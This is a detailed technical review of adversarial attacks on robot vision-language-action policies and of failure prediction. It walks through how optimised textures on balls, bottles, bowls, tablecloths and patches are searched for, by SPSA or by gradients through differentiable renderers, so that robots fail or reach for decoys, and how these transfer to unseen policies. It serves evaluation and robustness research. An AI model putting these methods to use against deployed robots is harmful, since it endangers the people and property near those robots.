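### Unusual but harmless, ordinary but harmful

An anomaly detector flags unfamiliar scenes as dangerous, but a policy may handle an unusual scene well. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that detectors meant to catch failures as they happen raised alarms during successful attempts on real robots in unfamiliar conditions. Those attempts were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have reflected real difficulty. *PREFAIL* (2026) finds that such detectors tend to predict failure too early in an attempt. RoboART predicts even earlier, before the robot moves.

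RoboART reduces this problem by measuring unfamiliarity inside the policy. But if a person standing near the table barely changes the output of the policy's encoder, the detector will rate the image as familiar. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) adds a second signal, uncertainty in the policy's planned actions, and raises an alarm only when both signals are high. This should cut false alarms, but it will miss failures where the policy reaches for the wrong object with low uncertainty.

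The opposite error matters more for distractors. In An and colleagues' experiment, moving one object across the table could sharply change the failure rate, even though the image contained the same things. If the object looks familiar in both places, an anomaly detector may treat the two scenes as equally safe. Majumdar and colleagues did not test this, because they compared types of change rather than object positions.

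### Video models that show success too often

Video models make a different kind of error. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve model configurations on actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too soon. The generated videos often showed the task succeeding anyway. The paper calls this "optimism bias" and suggests it arises because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

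Veo's predictions were too low rather than too high, so the direction of the error depends on the model. It can also depend on the action: Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model underestimated success for familiar actions and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for a worst-case search, because a policy thrown off course by a distractor is likely to make unfamiliar movements, and the model may then miss the failure.

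*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models, not including Veo, on small scene changes that sharply altered a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator. When an object moved, the best models identified the worse of two positions only 68.5% of the time. Across changes in position, angle and size, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the difference in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

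Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of scenes with large differences, so any imperfect model would tend to understate those differences. But a worst-case search needs to find these sharp changes. The models also gave inaccurate estimates of how often a policy made planning errors, such as choosing the wrong target, or execution errors, such as dropping the object. These estimates were off by 16 to 34 points on average.

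Some newer video models predict average success rates much more accurately. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 points, largely by no longer turning failed grasps into successes. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies. In both tests, however, the video model received action sequences that the policies had already produced, so it had to predict what those actions would do but not how a policy would respond to a scene that nobody had run.

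Training a policy inside a video model can hide the model's errors. *World-Gymnast* (2026) added random distractors to robot images and trained a policy on them inside a video model. The policy was the most robust of those compared, but the distractor test also took place in a video model. If that model makes failed grasps look successful, they will be rewarded in training and counted as successes in the test.

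### Searching with an imperfect predictor

A search for the worst scene makes prediction errors matter more because it selects the highest predictions, which tend to be overestimates. Suppose 1,000 scenes all have a true failure rate of 5%, and a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest prediction will typically be about 37%, and everything above 5% is error. With RoboART's score, a search would favour the strangest images that the editor can produce, whether or not the policy fails there. With a video model that overpredicts success, it might discard the worst scene because the robot succeeds in the generated video.

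The predictor can instead be used only to choose which real scenes to run, and the results can then be used to improve it. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this on real robots and needs at least 20% to 40% fewer trials than random testing to describe a policy's performance accurately. This saves fewer trials than skipping rollouts altogether, but every recorded failure was observed rather than predicted.

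## A textured ball optimised from rollouts alone

The searches over positions, orientations and scene colours varied two to 25 numbers. A surface pattern needs many more, because every point on it has its own colour. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, searched for a harmful pattern using only rollout results, without gradients or a model that predicts failures. The pattern covers a ball of 3 cm radius, which they call the Universal Adversarial Object. The same pattern has to work for two policies, 13 tasks and many positions on the table.

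*Eva-VLA* searched for the worst place to put an ordinary picture. Here the ball is placed at random, and the search changes the pattern on its surface. The pattern is a 128 by 128 pixel image wrapped around the ball, with three colour channels and therefore 49,152 values.

### Estimating a direction from two rollouts

To improve the pattern, the search has to know whether raising each colour value would make the policy do better or worse. Testing every value separately, once higher and once lower, would take 98,304 rollouts for a single step. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) needs only two:

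1. Toss a coin for each value to decide whether to raise or lower it by a small amount c.
2. Run the policy with all of these changes, then with all of the opposite changes.
3. Use the difference between the two results to estimate a slope for every value at once, and move each value a little way downhill.

The formula for the estimate is

> estimated slope of value i = [L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / (2c × Δᵢ)

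where P is the pattern, L is the loss (the number the search tries to lower), and Δ is the list of coin tosses, each +1 or −1.

Suppose the ball is a single colour and only its red and blue values can change. The loss is now 10. It rises by 4 for each unit of red and by 1 for each unit of blue, but the search doesn't know this. With c = 0.01:

| Coin tosses | First loss | Second loss | Estimated slope, red | Estimated slope, blue |
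|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red up, blue up | 10.05 | 9.95 | 5 | 5 |
| Red up, blue down | 10.03 | 9.97 | 3 | −3 |

The other two outcomes of the coin tosses swap the two rollouts and give the same estimates. The estimate of blue's slope has the wrong sign half the time, because SPSA can't separate blue's effect from red's. But the estimates average to the correct slopes, 4 and 1.

Spall (1998) explains in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* that these errors cancel out over many steps. In one of his examples, a controller for a wastewater plant had 412 adjustable values. SPSA used two evaluations per step and, after the first few steps, did about as well as a method that used 824 per step.

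### Why 49,152 colours make the estimate noisy

In the example, only red interferes with blue's estimate, but on the ball, 49,151 other values interfere with each estimate. If all the slopes have the same size, the typical error in one estimate is about 222 (√49,151) times the slope, and the estimate has the right sign only 50.2% of the time.

Many steps can still add up to a useful direction. Yang and colleagues ran 500 iterations for each combination of policy and task, or 13,000 updates across two policies and 13 tasks. Averaging over that many updates would reduce the error to about twice the slope if the slopes stayed constant and each rollout measured the loss exactly.

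Rollouts are noisy, and the search's loss gives task failure a weight of 0.45. If one of the two rollouts fails by chance, the search divides 0.45 by 0.02 and multiplies the result by its learning rate of 0.001. Every colour value then moves by 0.0225, more than twice the change that the search was testing. If colours run from 0 to 1, about 2,000 such jumps in random directions would typically move a value by the whole range.

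The problem grows as c shrinks. c starts at 0.01 and falls by 5% at a time, though the paper doesn't specify how often. After 45 reductions, each of the two balls being compared would differ from the current one by only about a quarter of a brightness level on the usual 256-level scale. A chance failure would then move every value by more than 0.2.

Spall notes that averaging several estimates before each update reduces the noise but requires more evaluations. The ball search took about a week on one graphics processor even with only one estimate per update, so it is plausible that part of the final pattern is accidental.

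### What the search rewards

The loss has three terms for disrupting the robot:

- **Trajectory deviation** (weight 0.30) compares the gripper's path with its path when no ball is present. Later steps count more, because small errors there can ruin a grasp.
- **Task failure** (weight 0.45) applies when a task that succeeded without the ball fails with it.
- **Jerky motion** (weight 0.20) measures how sharply the gripper changes direction from one step to the next, from 0 for a straight line to 2 for a full reversal.

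A fourth term, with a weight of 0.05, favours smooth patterns that are easier to print and less conspicuous.

As printed, the first two terms have the wrong sign. The algorithm lowers the total loss, so with these signs it would keep the robot close to its normal path and help it succeed. The accompanying text describes the opposite aim, so the signs are probably a misprint.

The deviation and jerkiness terms guide the search when both versions of the ball lead to the same outcome. *Eva-VLA* used differences in the actions for the same purpose.

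### Results in easy and hard scenes

Yang and colleagues tested π0 and RDT, a 1.2-billion-parameter policy for two-armed robots, in the RoboTwin simulator. They chose 13 of its 50 tasks, favouring those with high success rates, such as grabbing a roller or opening a laptop. An overhead camera and a camera on each wrist provided the images. They placed the ball at random where at least two cameras could see it, but they mention no rule to keep it away from the target or out of the arm's path.

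Each task was run with ten random seeds. A rate such as 83% requires more than ten rollouts, so each seed probably covers several rollouts. RoboTwin 2.0 evaluations usually use 100 rollouts per task and setting, according to *Inline Memory Meets Reusable Skills* (2026).

Averaging the results for the 13 tasks gives:

| Policy and scenes | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Drop | Share of successes lost |
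|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 points | 54% |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 points | 94% |
| π0, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 points | 52% |
| π0, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 points | 95% |

(The paper's own average success rates differ from these by up to 2.4 points, but its average drops are the same.)

The headline drop of 31.2% to 39.9% is therefore in percentage points. The ball eliminated about half of the successes in easy scenes and almost all in hard scenes. The drop in points looks similar in both because the policies already failed in about two thirds of hard rollouts without the ball.

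Hard scenes contain irrelevant objects as well as unfamiliar lighting and surfaces. The simulator adds these objects without letting them overlap and leaves out any that resemble those the task requires (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *RoboTwin 2.0*). The standard protocol trains each policy only on clean scenes, so hard scenes are unfamiliar to it even without an added ball.

The low success rate without the ball also depends on the version of the policy. In *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026), π0 succeeded in 95% of hard rollouts on the bottle-adjusting task and 94% on the roller task. In the ball experiment, the corresponding rates without the ball were 58% and 78%. Nobody has tested whether a version with the higher success rates in ordinary clutter would also succeed with the ball present.

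### The printed ball

Yang and colleagues then 3D-printed the ball and tested it on a real two-armed Aloha robot in five of the tasks. RDT's average success rate fell 25.6 points, from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's fell 31.8 points, from 60.2% to 28.4%.

The paper summarises this as a "transfer rate", the drop in success on the real robot divided by the drop in easy simulated scenes. The rate is 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π0, and it stays between 79% and 84% across all ten combinations of policy and task. This is surprisingly uniform, because even with 100 trials per success rate, chance alone should make each ratio vary by at least 15 points or so in either direction. The paper doesn't give the number of real trials, so the close agreement is hard to interpret.

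### Was it the pattern or the ball?

Yang and colleagues compared runs with the optimised ball to runs without a ball. They did not test a plain or randomly coloured ball, either in simulation or on the real robot.

Ordinary clutter can also lower success, so a plain ball would show how much of the drop in success comes from adding any object of that size. A randomly coloured ball would show how much more comes from a conspicuous pattern. Only the drop beyond that is due to the search. The random ball is especially important here because chance failures may have shaped much of the optimised pattern.

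Some of the paper's other results partly fill this gap. To see which terms of the loss mattered, the researchers optimised more balls with some terms left out. These are the drops in easy scenes, in percentage points:

| Terms used to disrupt the robot | RDT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.3 | 39.9 |
| Deviation and failure | 25.7 | 32.9 |
| Failure and jerkiness | 22.9 | 26.8 |
| Deviation and jerkiness | 18.6 | 22.4 |
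| Failure only | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| Deviation only | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Jerkiness only | 8.2 | 11.6 |

The ball optimised for all three terms did the most harm, followed by all the balls optimised for two terms, then all those optimised for one. If the harm were unrelated to what the search was optimising, the seven balls would fall into this order about once in 140 times, so the search probably contributed to the harm.

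With the ball optimised to cause jerky motion (last row), RDT dropped about 8 points and π0 about 12. A plain ball would presumably do no more harm than this one. If so, most of the full drop comes from the pattern rather than the ball's presence.

Two more results support this. A ball with a radius of 5 cm did less harm than the 3 cm one, although it should obstruct the arm more. Yang and colleagues explain that the larger ball was often partly outside the cameras' view. When only one camera could see the ball, the average drop was between 14 and 19 points, about half as large as when all three could. But a ball that fewer cameras can see may also be further from where the arm is working, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of seeing the ball from the effect of obstruction.

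These results don't show how a random pattern would compare. It might do as little harm as the ball in the last row, or nearly as much as the ball in the first row.

### A tablecloth with the missing controls

*RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the full set of comparisons for a patterned tablecloth, testing policies with no cloth, a plain cloth, cloths with random patterns and a cloth with an optimised pattern. The random patterns had the same contrast as the optimised one and nearly the same amount of difference between neighbouring colours. The simulated cloth can't collide with anything, so it affects the policies only through the cameras.

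The search used gradients from one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, and the resulting cloth was then tested on others. These are the success rates, with RoboTwin tasks in the last four rows:

| Policy and test | No cloth | Plain cloth | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 89.8% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 94.0% | 92.8% | 86.4% | 49.0% |
| π0.5, adjusting a bottle | 92.2% | 82.0% | 72.3% | 67.2% |
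| X-VLA, adjusting a bottle | 85.2% | 53.1% | 50.4% | 14.1% |
| X-VLA, hammering a block | 75.0% | 57.0% | 42.0% | 2.0% |
| X-VLA, placing a cup | 53.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

In the last row, X-VLA drops 50 points between the first column and the last, but the search for an optimised cloth accounts for at most three of them. Putting any cloth on the table accounts for 34, and giving it a random pattern accounts for another 13. Without these controls, the whole drop would appear to come from the optimisation.

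In other rows the search clearly matters. In LIBERO, a plain cloth barely affects π0.5, a random pattern lowers its score by another six points, and the optimised pattern lowers it by a further 37. The size of each effect varies so much between policies and tasks that a control from one experiment can't replace a missing control in another.

In RoboTwin, the simulator used for the ball, a plain cloth alone reduced performance by 10 to 34 points. A plain ball would probably reduce it less, because the cloth measures 60 by 40 cm and fills much more of the image.

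Liu and colleagues also tested a pattern from Tex3D, a method that recolours an object the robot has to handle. Applying such a pattern slightly changes how the simulator draws the object, even if the colours stay the same. π0 succeeded in 148 of 160 rollouts with the original bowl, 154 with a bowl put through this process without recolouring, and 151 with the optimised bowl. The pattern had been optimised against a different policy, so these results show that it didn't transfer to π0, but not whether it affects the policy it was optimised against.

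### Searching fewer numbers

*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also searches for textures without gradients, but it varies 128 numbers instead of choosing every colour separately. A small network and an image generator turn those numbers into a natural-looking picture. The search learns from rollouts but also uses the policy's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its actions, so it needs more access to the policy than the ball search did.

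They put each texture in the same corner of the camera image and compared it with a plain colour there. Averaged over two policies and the four LIBERO suites, the success rate was 84.2% with the plain colour, 79.2% with unoptimised natural textures, and 40.0% with the textures from the search.

The paper's main measure makes the unoptimised textures look more harmful than the drop in overall success does. It counts only rollouts that succeeded with the plain colour, and 19.7% of those failed with an unoptimised texture. Overall success fell by only five points because some rollouts that had failed with the plain colour succeeded with the texture. Much of the 19.7% is therefore ordinary variation between attempts. The figure for the optimised textures was 57.9%, far more than such variation could explain.

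## Textures optimised with gradients: a decoy bottle, Tex3D and UniTexture

Yang and colleagues searched for a harmful ball by estimating a gradient with 49,152 components from two noisy rollouts, so the estimate of each component was almost useless on its own. A white-box search can calculate the whole gradient from a single camera image, without moving the robot. It needs the policy's weights and a renderer that tracks which surface colours produce which pixels. Researchers have used this approach on a mustard bottle that is not part of the task but lures the gripper away from a soup can, and on the bowls and cartons that the robot has to handle.

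### From an action error to a surface colour

The search starts with a loss computed from the policy's output, such as how closely an action matches the normal one. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, then calculates the gradient for each pixel of the camera image, which is how much the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Someone who can only paint an object cannot set pixels directly, so the search must convert these gradients into gradients for the colours on the object's surface.

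This conversion is simple when the object and camera stay still, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, explain. Each pixel is then a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant:

> image = M × texture + b

M holds the weights, and b covers everything that doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background. Suppose one pixel shows the border between surface colours A and B, and its brightness is 0.6A + 0.3B + 0.05. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness in this pixel, it rises by 1.2 for each unit of A and by 0.6 for each unit of B. If A also has a weight of 0.5 in another pixel, where the loss falls by 1 for each unit of brightness, the loss rises by a total of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 for each unit of A.

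A differentiable renderer does this bookkeeping for the whole image. One widely used example is Nvdiffrast, which *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes. MuJoCo, the simulator behind LIBERO, draws images but provides no such slopes. The robot searches therefore draw the object twice. MuJoCo draws the complete scene, the differentiable renderer draws only the textured object from the same viewpoint, and a mask combines the two:

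> policy's image = mask × object + (1 − mask) × simulator's image

The mask is 1 where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, so a gripper passing in front of the object still hides it.

The two renderings have to match closely, or the search may exploit differences between the renderers that vanish in the real simulator. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) copied the object's pose, the camera's viewpoint and the lighting from MuJoCo at every step. Its textures made OpenVLA fail in 88.1% of rollouts. The rate fell to 76.8% without the lighting match and to 65.8% without the match in pose and viewpoint. Rendering the whole scene with Nvdiffrast was no better (84.6%) and took about 25 seconds per step instead of seven.

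The mismatch between renderers is worse with a large surface. In *RefCloth*, the tablecloth study, Liu and colleagues found that changing the renderer altered OpenVLA-OFT's internal features by 9% to 26% even with a plain cloth. A search that compares a patterned cloth in one renderer with a plain cloth in the other will partly optimise this fixed difference. Using the same renderer for both cloths removed the difference, and π0.5's success rate with the finished cloth fell from 61.5% to 49.0%.

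The gradient stops at the policy's next output, so only rollouts can show whether the changed actions ruin the task.

### Averaging over many poses

A texture optimised for one view can lose its effect when the camera moves a few degrees. Athalye and colleagues addressed this with "expectation over transformation", which minimises the average loss over a range of views:

> best texture = the one that minimises E[loss(texture, pose)], with poses drawn at random from a stated range

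At each step, the search draws a batch of poses, calculates the gradient for each one and averages the results. The effects of a colour change that helps in one pose and hurts in the others mostly cancel out. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses and varied the distance, lighting and background. For printed objects, they added camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.

An image classifier labelled a printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. It recognised both objects every time when they were printed with ordinary textures. Fooling the classifier across a wider range of poses generally requires a larger change to the texture.

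Liu and colleagues ran their tablecloth search with and without randomly rotating, mirroring and shifting the pattern. π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of LIBERO rollouts with the cloth optimised under these random changes, and in 80.5% with the cloth optimised without them. The second figure is only about six points below its success rate with random patterns, so most of the benefit of optimising disappeared without the random changes.

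### A bottle that attracts the gripper

When a robot has a camera on its wrist, its movements change what the camera sees. If the camera turns away from a patterned object, the pattern can no longer affect the robot. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) designed the search in *Beyond the Patch* to account for this.

Their policy is much smaller than the VLAs in the other experiments. It processes wrist-camera images with ResNet18 (a small image-recognition network) and moves a simulated gripper towards a tomato soup can. It learned this one task by reinforcement learning and receives no written instruction. It only has to reach the can, not grasp or lift it.

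The search repaints a mustard bottle standing nearby. Its main loss rewards actions that bring the gripper to the bottle:

> pose loss = (1 − cos θ) + 0.1 × distance

Here θ is the angle between the direction in which the gripper would point after the action and the direction to the bottle, and the distance is from the gripper's intended position to the bottle. If the gripper would point 60 degrees away from the bottle at a distance of 40 cm, the loss is 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54, assuming distances are in metres. Turning to face the bottle would remove 0.5, while moving 10 cm closer would remove only 0.01. The loss therefore falls mostly when the gripper, and the camera attached to it, point at the bottle, which keeps the pattern in view for the next step.

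Another loss shifts the policy's visual attention. Lee and colleagues calculate a saliency map, which is bright where the image features have the most influence on the size of the action:

> saliency loss = average saliency on the can − average saliency on the bottle

If the average is 0.6 on the can and 0.2 on the bottle, the loss is 0.4. A texture that changes these values to 0.3 and 0.5 lowers the loss to −0.2. The search adds this loss to the pose loss with a weight of 0.01. Where the gradients of the two losses conflict, the search removes the opposing parts.

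The search runs the policy for ten steps at a time with the current texture to obtain realistic views. It starts with distant views, where only broad patches of colour are visible, and gradually moves closer to refine the details. The whole process takes about five hours on one graphics card.

Lee and colleagues tested each texture in 500 episodes per setting, with the bottle starting in one of five distance ranges. They used only starting arrangements in which the original policy could succeed. These are the averages over the five ranges:

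| Search | Gripper went to the bottle | Gripper failed to reach the can |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.36% | 81.76% |
| Without the saliency loss | 78.08% | 79.36% |
| Without the pose loss | 73.80% | 75.60% |
| All distances mixed from the start | 73.72% | 75.44% |
| Close views first | 67.04% | 69.36% |
| Untargeted loss | 0.04% | 15.20% |

Almost every failure with the full method was a wrong-target failure. The saliency loss adds little to the pose loss, although it also works well by itself.

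The untargeted loss rewards any change in the action and less attention to the can. With the resulting texture, the gripper went to the bottle about once in 2,500 episodes. Lee and colleagues explain that the disturbance is intermittent because the policy recovers once the bottle leaves the camera's view. The result is also a partial control, since it shows that an altered bottle does not normally attract the gripper.

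A flat pattern works less well from the side. To test this, Lee and colleagues optimised the top of a thin block in the same way. When the camera looked almost straight at the pattern, the gripper went to the block in 73% of episodes and to the solid object in 78%. At the most oblique angles, these rates fell to 10.6% and 34.2%.

### The decoy on other networks and a real robot

The bottle also misled policies with other image networks, although the search had used only the ResNet18 policy. Redirection was 71.20% with ResNet34, 59.68% with VGG16 and 56.68% with Inception-v3, compared with 79.08% for ResNet18 in the same test. The texture unsurprisingly transferred best to ResNet34, which is a deeper version of ResNet18.

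For the hardware test, Lee and colleagues made a patterned cube and a patterned cylinder and used a Fetch robot with a wrist camera. Each result below comes from 30 trials, which combined five starting gripper poses with six object poses. The gripper reached an object if it came within 10 cm of that object and was closer to it than to any other.

| Robot's target | Decoy | Redirected in simulation | Redirected on the real robot |
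|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 71.60% | 60.00% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76.20% | 73.33% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 72.80% | 50.00% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 75.40% | 53.33% |

Lee and colleagues call the loss of performance slight. That description fits the soup can better than the cube-shaped target, for which the loss exceeds 20 points. With 30 trials, each rate has a margin of error of up to 18 points in either direction. Lee and colleagues report no trials with a plain cube or cylinder. This control matters most for the cube-shaped target, because a policy might sometimes confuse it with another cube regardless of the pattern.

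The decoys kept some of their effect in harder conditions. With 40% to 70% of the decoy hidden, the real robot went to it in 43% of trials with the soup can and 37% with the other target. Under changing coloured light from a monitor, the rates fell to 37% and 33%.

### Tex3D: repainting the object the robot needs

Chen and colleagues put the texture on the object that the robot must handle in LIBERO. The object keeps its shape, weight and position, so the task remains physically possible. They attacked OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5.

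A LIBERO rollout lasts hundreds of frames, and a wrong movement matters more at some moments than at others. Tex3D selects the important moments from the images alone:

1. A pretrained image encoder turns each frame into a list of features, fₜ.
2. The speed of change is vₜ = ‖fₜ₊₁ − fₜ₋₁‖ / 2, and the change in speed is |vₜ − vₜ₋₁|.
3. The method rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 over the rollout. The larger of the two is the frame's score, sₜ.
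4. Each frame's loss gets a weight proportional to exp(sₜ/τ), where τ is a constant that controls how strongly the search favours high scores.

If τ is 0.5, for example, a frame with a score of 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with a score of 0.2. In a sample rollout, the values were 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while reaching, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 while carrying the object and 0.20 while putting it down. (Chen and colleagues call these weights, but weights calculated this way would add up to 1 over the whole rollout, so they are probably the scores.)

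Selecting frames this way makes the attack more effective, but most of the harm occurs without it. OpenVLA failed in 88.1% of rollouts with the selection, 82.1% with equal weights for every frame and 73.7% with random weights.

The search also varies fewer numbers than the ball search. It sets a colour at each corner of the triangles that make up the object's surface and blends the colours between corners. The resulting patterns are smooth, which should make them less dependent on the quirks of one policy.

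With ordinary textures, OpenVLA failed in 24.1% of rollouts on average and the other three policies in 3% to 5%. The table shows failure rates with random noise on the object, followed by the rates with an optimised texture and no particular wrong action as the goal:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.6% → 95.8% | 18.8% → 81.1% | 28.8% → 84.8% | 52.2% → 90.9% |
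| OpenVLA-OFT | 8.8% → 78.6% | 3.6% → 70.6% | 5.4% → 76.8% | 10.9% → 78.2% |
| π0 | 11.8% → 74.9% | 8.6% → 68.9% | 9.6% → 70.3% | 12.7% → 72.9% |
| π0.5 | 7.7% → 71.8% | 6.9% → 65.2% | 5.5% → 69.7% | 9.3% → 70.6% |

A version that steers the gripper towards a chosen wrong target raised these rates by only one to six points. In *Beyond the Patch*, by contrast, the untargeted search almost failed. The position of the pattern may explain much of the difference, because a robot can turn its camera away from a mustard bottle it doesn't need but has to approach the bowl it must pick up.

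Repainting a task object could make the instruction wrong, since the Spatial tasks ask for a "black bowl". Chen and colleagues tested this by making the objects plain green, red, yellow or blue. OpenVLA's failure rate on Spatial rose from 15.6% to between 18.8% and 24.4%, so a wrong colour name explains little of the 95.8% failure rate. Failure rates also rose sharply when the search could change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, which is hard to see.

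Random noise is a weaker control than it appears, because much of it averages out in the camera image. If a pixel covers 25 independently coloured points, averaging reduces the noise to a fifth, so the object looks nearly plain from a distance. The optimised textures have broader patches that remain visible after averaging. The random tablecloths in *RefCloth* matched the optimised one more closely, and they lowered π0's success by 20 percentage points compared with a plain cloth. A smoother random texture might therefore lower success more than the random noise in the table did, though probably not enough to close gaps of 40 to 70 points.

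Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed patterned objects for a Franka arm with one camera and ran each task 100 times. The arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials, depending on where the object stood. With flat printed patches, it failed in 40.8% to 50.8% of trials, or 49.8% to 56.6% when the patches were optimised by averaging over different views. These figures compare one attack with another and don't isolate the effect of the pattern.

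### UniTexture: one texture for ten tasks

An attacker who doesn't know what the robot will do next has limited use for a separate texture for every task. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) optimised one texture for all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite. At each step, it mixed frames and instructions from different tasks and averaged the gradients, much as other searches average over poses.

They repainted either a plate or a bowl and tried to make the policy move the gripper upwards. These are the success rates, each from 100 rollouts:

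| Policy and suite | Object | Original texture | Random noise | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Plate | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Bowl | 77% | 53% | 25% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Plate | 77% | 67% | 58% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Bowl | 78% | 62% | 29% |
| π0.5, Spatial | Plate | 100% | 97% | 33% |
| π0.5, Spatial | Bowl | 99% | 98% | 40% |
| π0.5, Goal | Plate | 96% | 97% | 77% |
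| π0.5, Goal | Bowl | 95% | 95% | 72% |

The average success rate is 48.4% with an optimised texture, compared with 90.0% in unaltered scenes. For π0.5, optimisation accounts for nearly all of the drop. For OpenVLA, it often accounts for about half. With the bowl in Spatial, for example, random noise lowers the success rate by 24 points and optimisation lowers it by another 28.

The two policies also fail differently. Dai and colleagues compared each action with the one the policy would have chosen from the unaltered image at the same moment. On Spatial, the textures raised π0.5's vertical command by an average of 0.11 with the plate and 0.18 with the bowl, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one failed attempt, the arm alternated between moving up and correcting downwards. OpenVLA's success rate dropped most with the bowl on Spatial, but its average vertical command there moved only slightly down,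 so the texture disrupted the policy without pushing it consistently in one direction.

The attack's effect also depends on which wrong action it targets. With the plate on Spatial, π0.5 succeeded in 33% of rollouts when the texture pushed the gripper up, 38% to 68% when it pushed horizontally, and 91% when it pushed down. A gripper has to descend to pick something up, so a downward push often moves it in the direction it should go anyway.

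### What generality costs

Comparing UniTexture with Tex3D gives a rough idea of the cost of using one texture for many tasks. On the same two policies and two suites, Tex3D's targeted textures caused an average failure rate of 82%, while UniTexture's caused 52%. The difference is uneven:

| Policy and suite | Failure with Tex3D | Failure with UniTexture |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 96.7% | 47% (plate), 75% (bowl) |
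| OpenVLA, Goal | 86.9% | 42% (plate), 71% (bowl) |
| π0.5, Spatial | 72.9% | 67% (plate), 60% (bowl) |
| π0.5, Goal | 71.3% | 23% (plate), 28% (bowl) |

Other differences between the methods contribute to these gaps. On the project page for *Tex3D*, Chen and colleagues list Goal tasks in which the repainted object is a plate, a bowl or a packet of cream cheese, so they chose an object to suit the task. UniTexture repaints the same bowl or plate throughout, including in tasks where the robot doesn't have to touch it. Tex3D also steers the gripper towards another target, whereas UniTexture always pushes it up. Measuring how much effectiveness is lost by sharing one texture across tasks would require using UniTexture's method to optimise a texture for each task and comparing the results with the shared one.

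The tablecloth experiments came closer to such a test. Liu and colleagues optimised one cloth on images from a single Spatial task and another on images from four. Across all forty LIBERO tasks, the single-task cloth reduced π0's success by 66 points and the four-task cloth by 63, compared with a plain cloth. Both reduced π0.5's success by 44 points. As long as the search varied the pattern's position and angle, a cloth optimised for one task also worked on the others. A cloth is visible in every task, so it may lose less of its effect across tasks than a bowl does.

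### What an outsider could do without the weights

Developers can calculate gradients through their own policies, and anyone can do so for policies with public weights, such as OpenVLA. A tester given only the finished robot may see just its movements. That tester can search using rollouts, as Yang and colleagues did, or optimise a texture on a public policy, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the robot.

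Attacks optimised on one policy often fail on another. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2026), Lu, Yu and colleagues state that most existing patches overfit to one model and don't work on others. Results for object textures are inconsistent even for the same pair of policies. Chen and colleagues report that textures optimised on OpenVLA made π0.5 fail in 28% to 37% of rollouts. In *UniTexture*, textures optimised on OpenVLA left π0.5 with a success rate of 92% to 97%, almost as high as normal. Textures optimised on π0.5 worked much better against OpenVLA, reducing its success rate to between 26% and 61%, but OpenVLA is also sensitive to random noise, which partly explains the drop.

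Better results come from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They optimised a flat patch, 25 cm on each side, using only FastWAM, a policy that combines action generation with a model of how the scene will change. They placed the patch under the object that the robot had to pick up and tested it on four other policies. The table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites, with the better of their two patches for each policy:

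| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used in the search) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

π0 did worse than FastWAM, even though the search never used π0. An outsider without access to the weights can therefore sometimes do as much harm as someone who has them.

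The position of the patch mattered almost as much as its pattern. At three fixed spots on the table, the same patches left success rates between 50% and 91%. In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put the patch under the second object. The five policies succeeded in 17 of 600 rollouts, and in 89% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. Someone could therefore influence which part of a task fails by moving the printed patch, without running another search.

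An outsider would still need more than a surrogate, because these searches use exact camera positions, object shapes and lighting, all of which a simulator provides. Dai and colleagues came closer to an outsider's situation by estimating the lighting and the object's shininess from ordinary images, but they still took the camera and object positions from the simulator.

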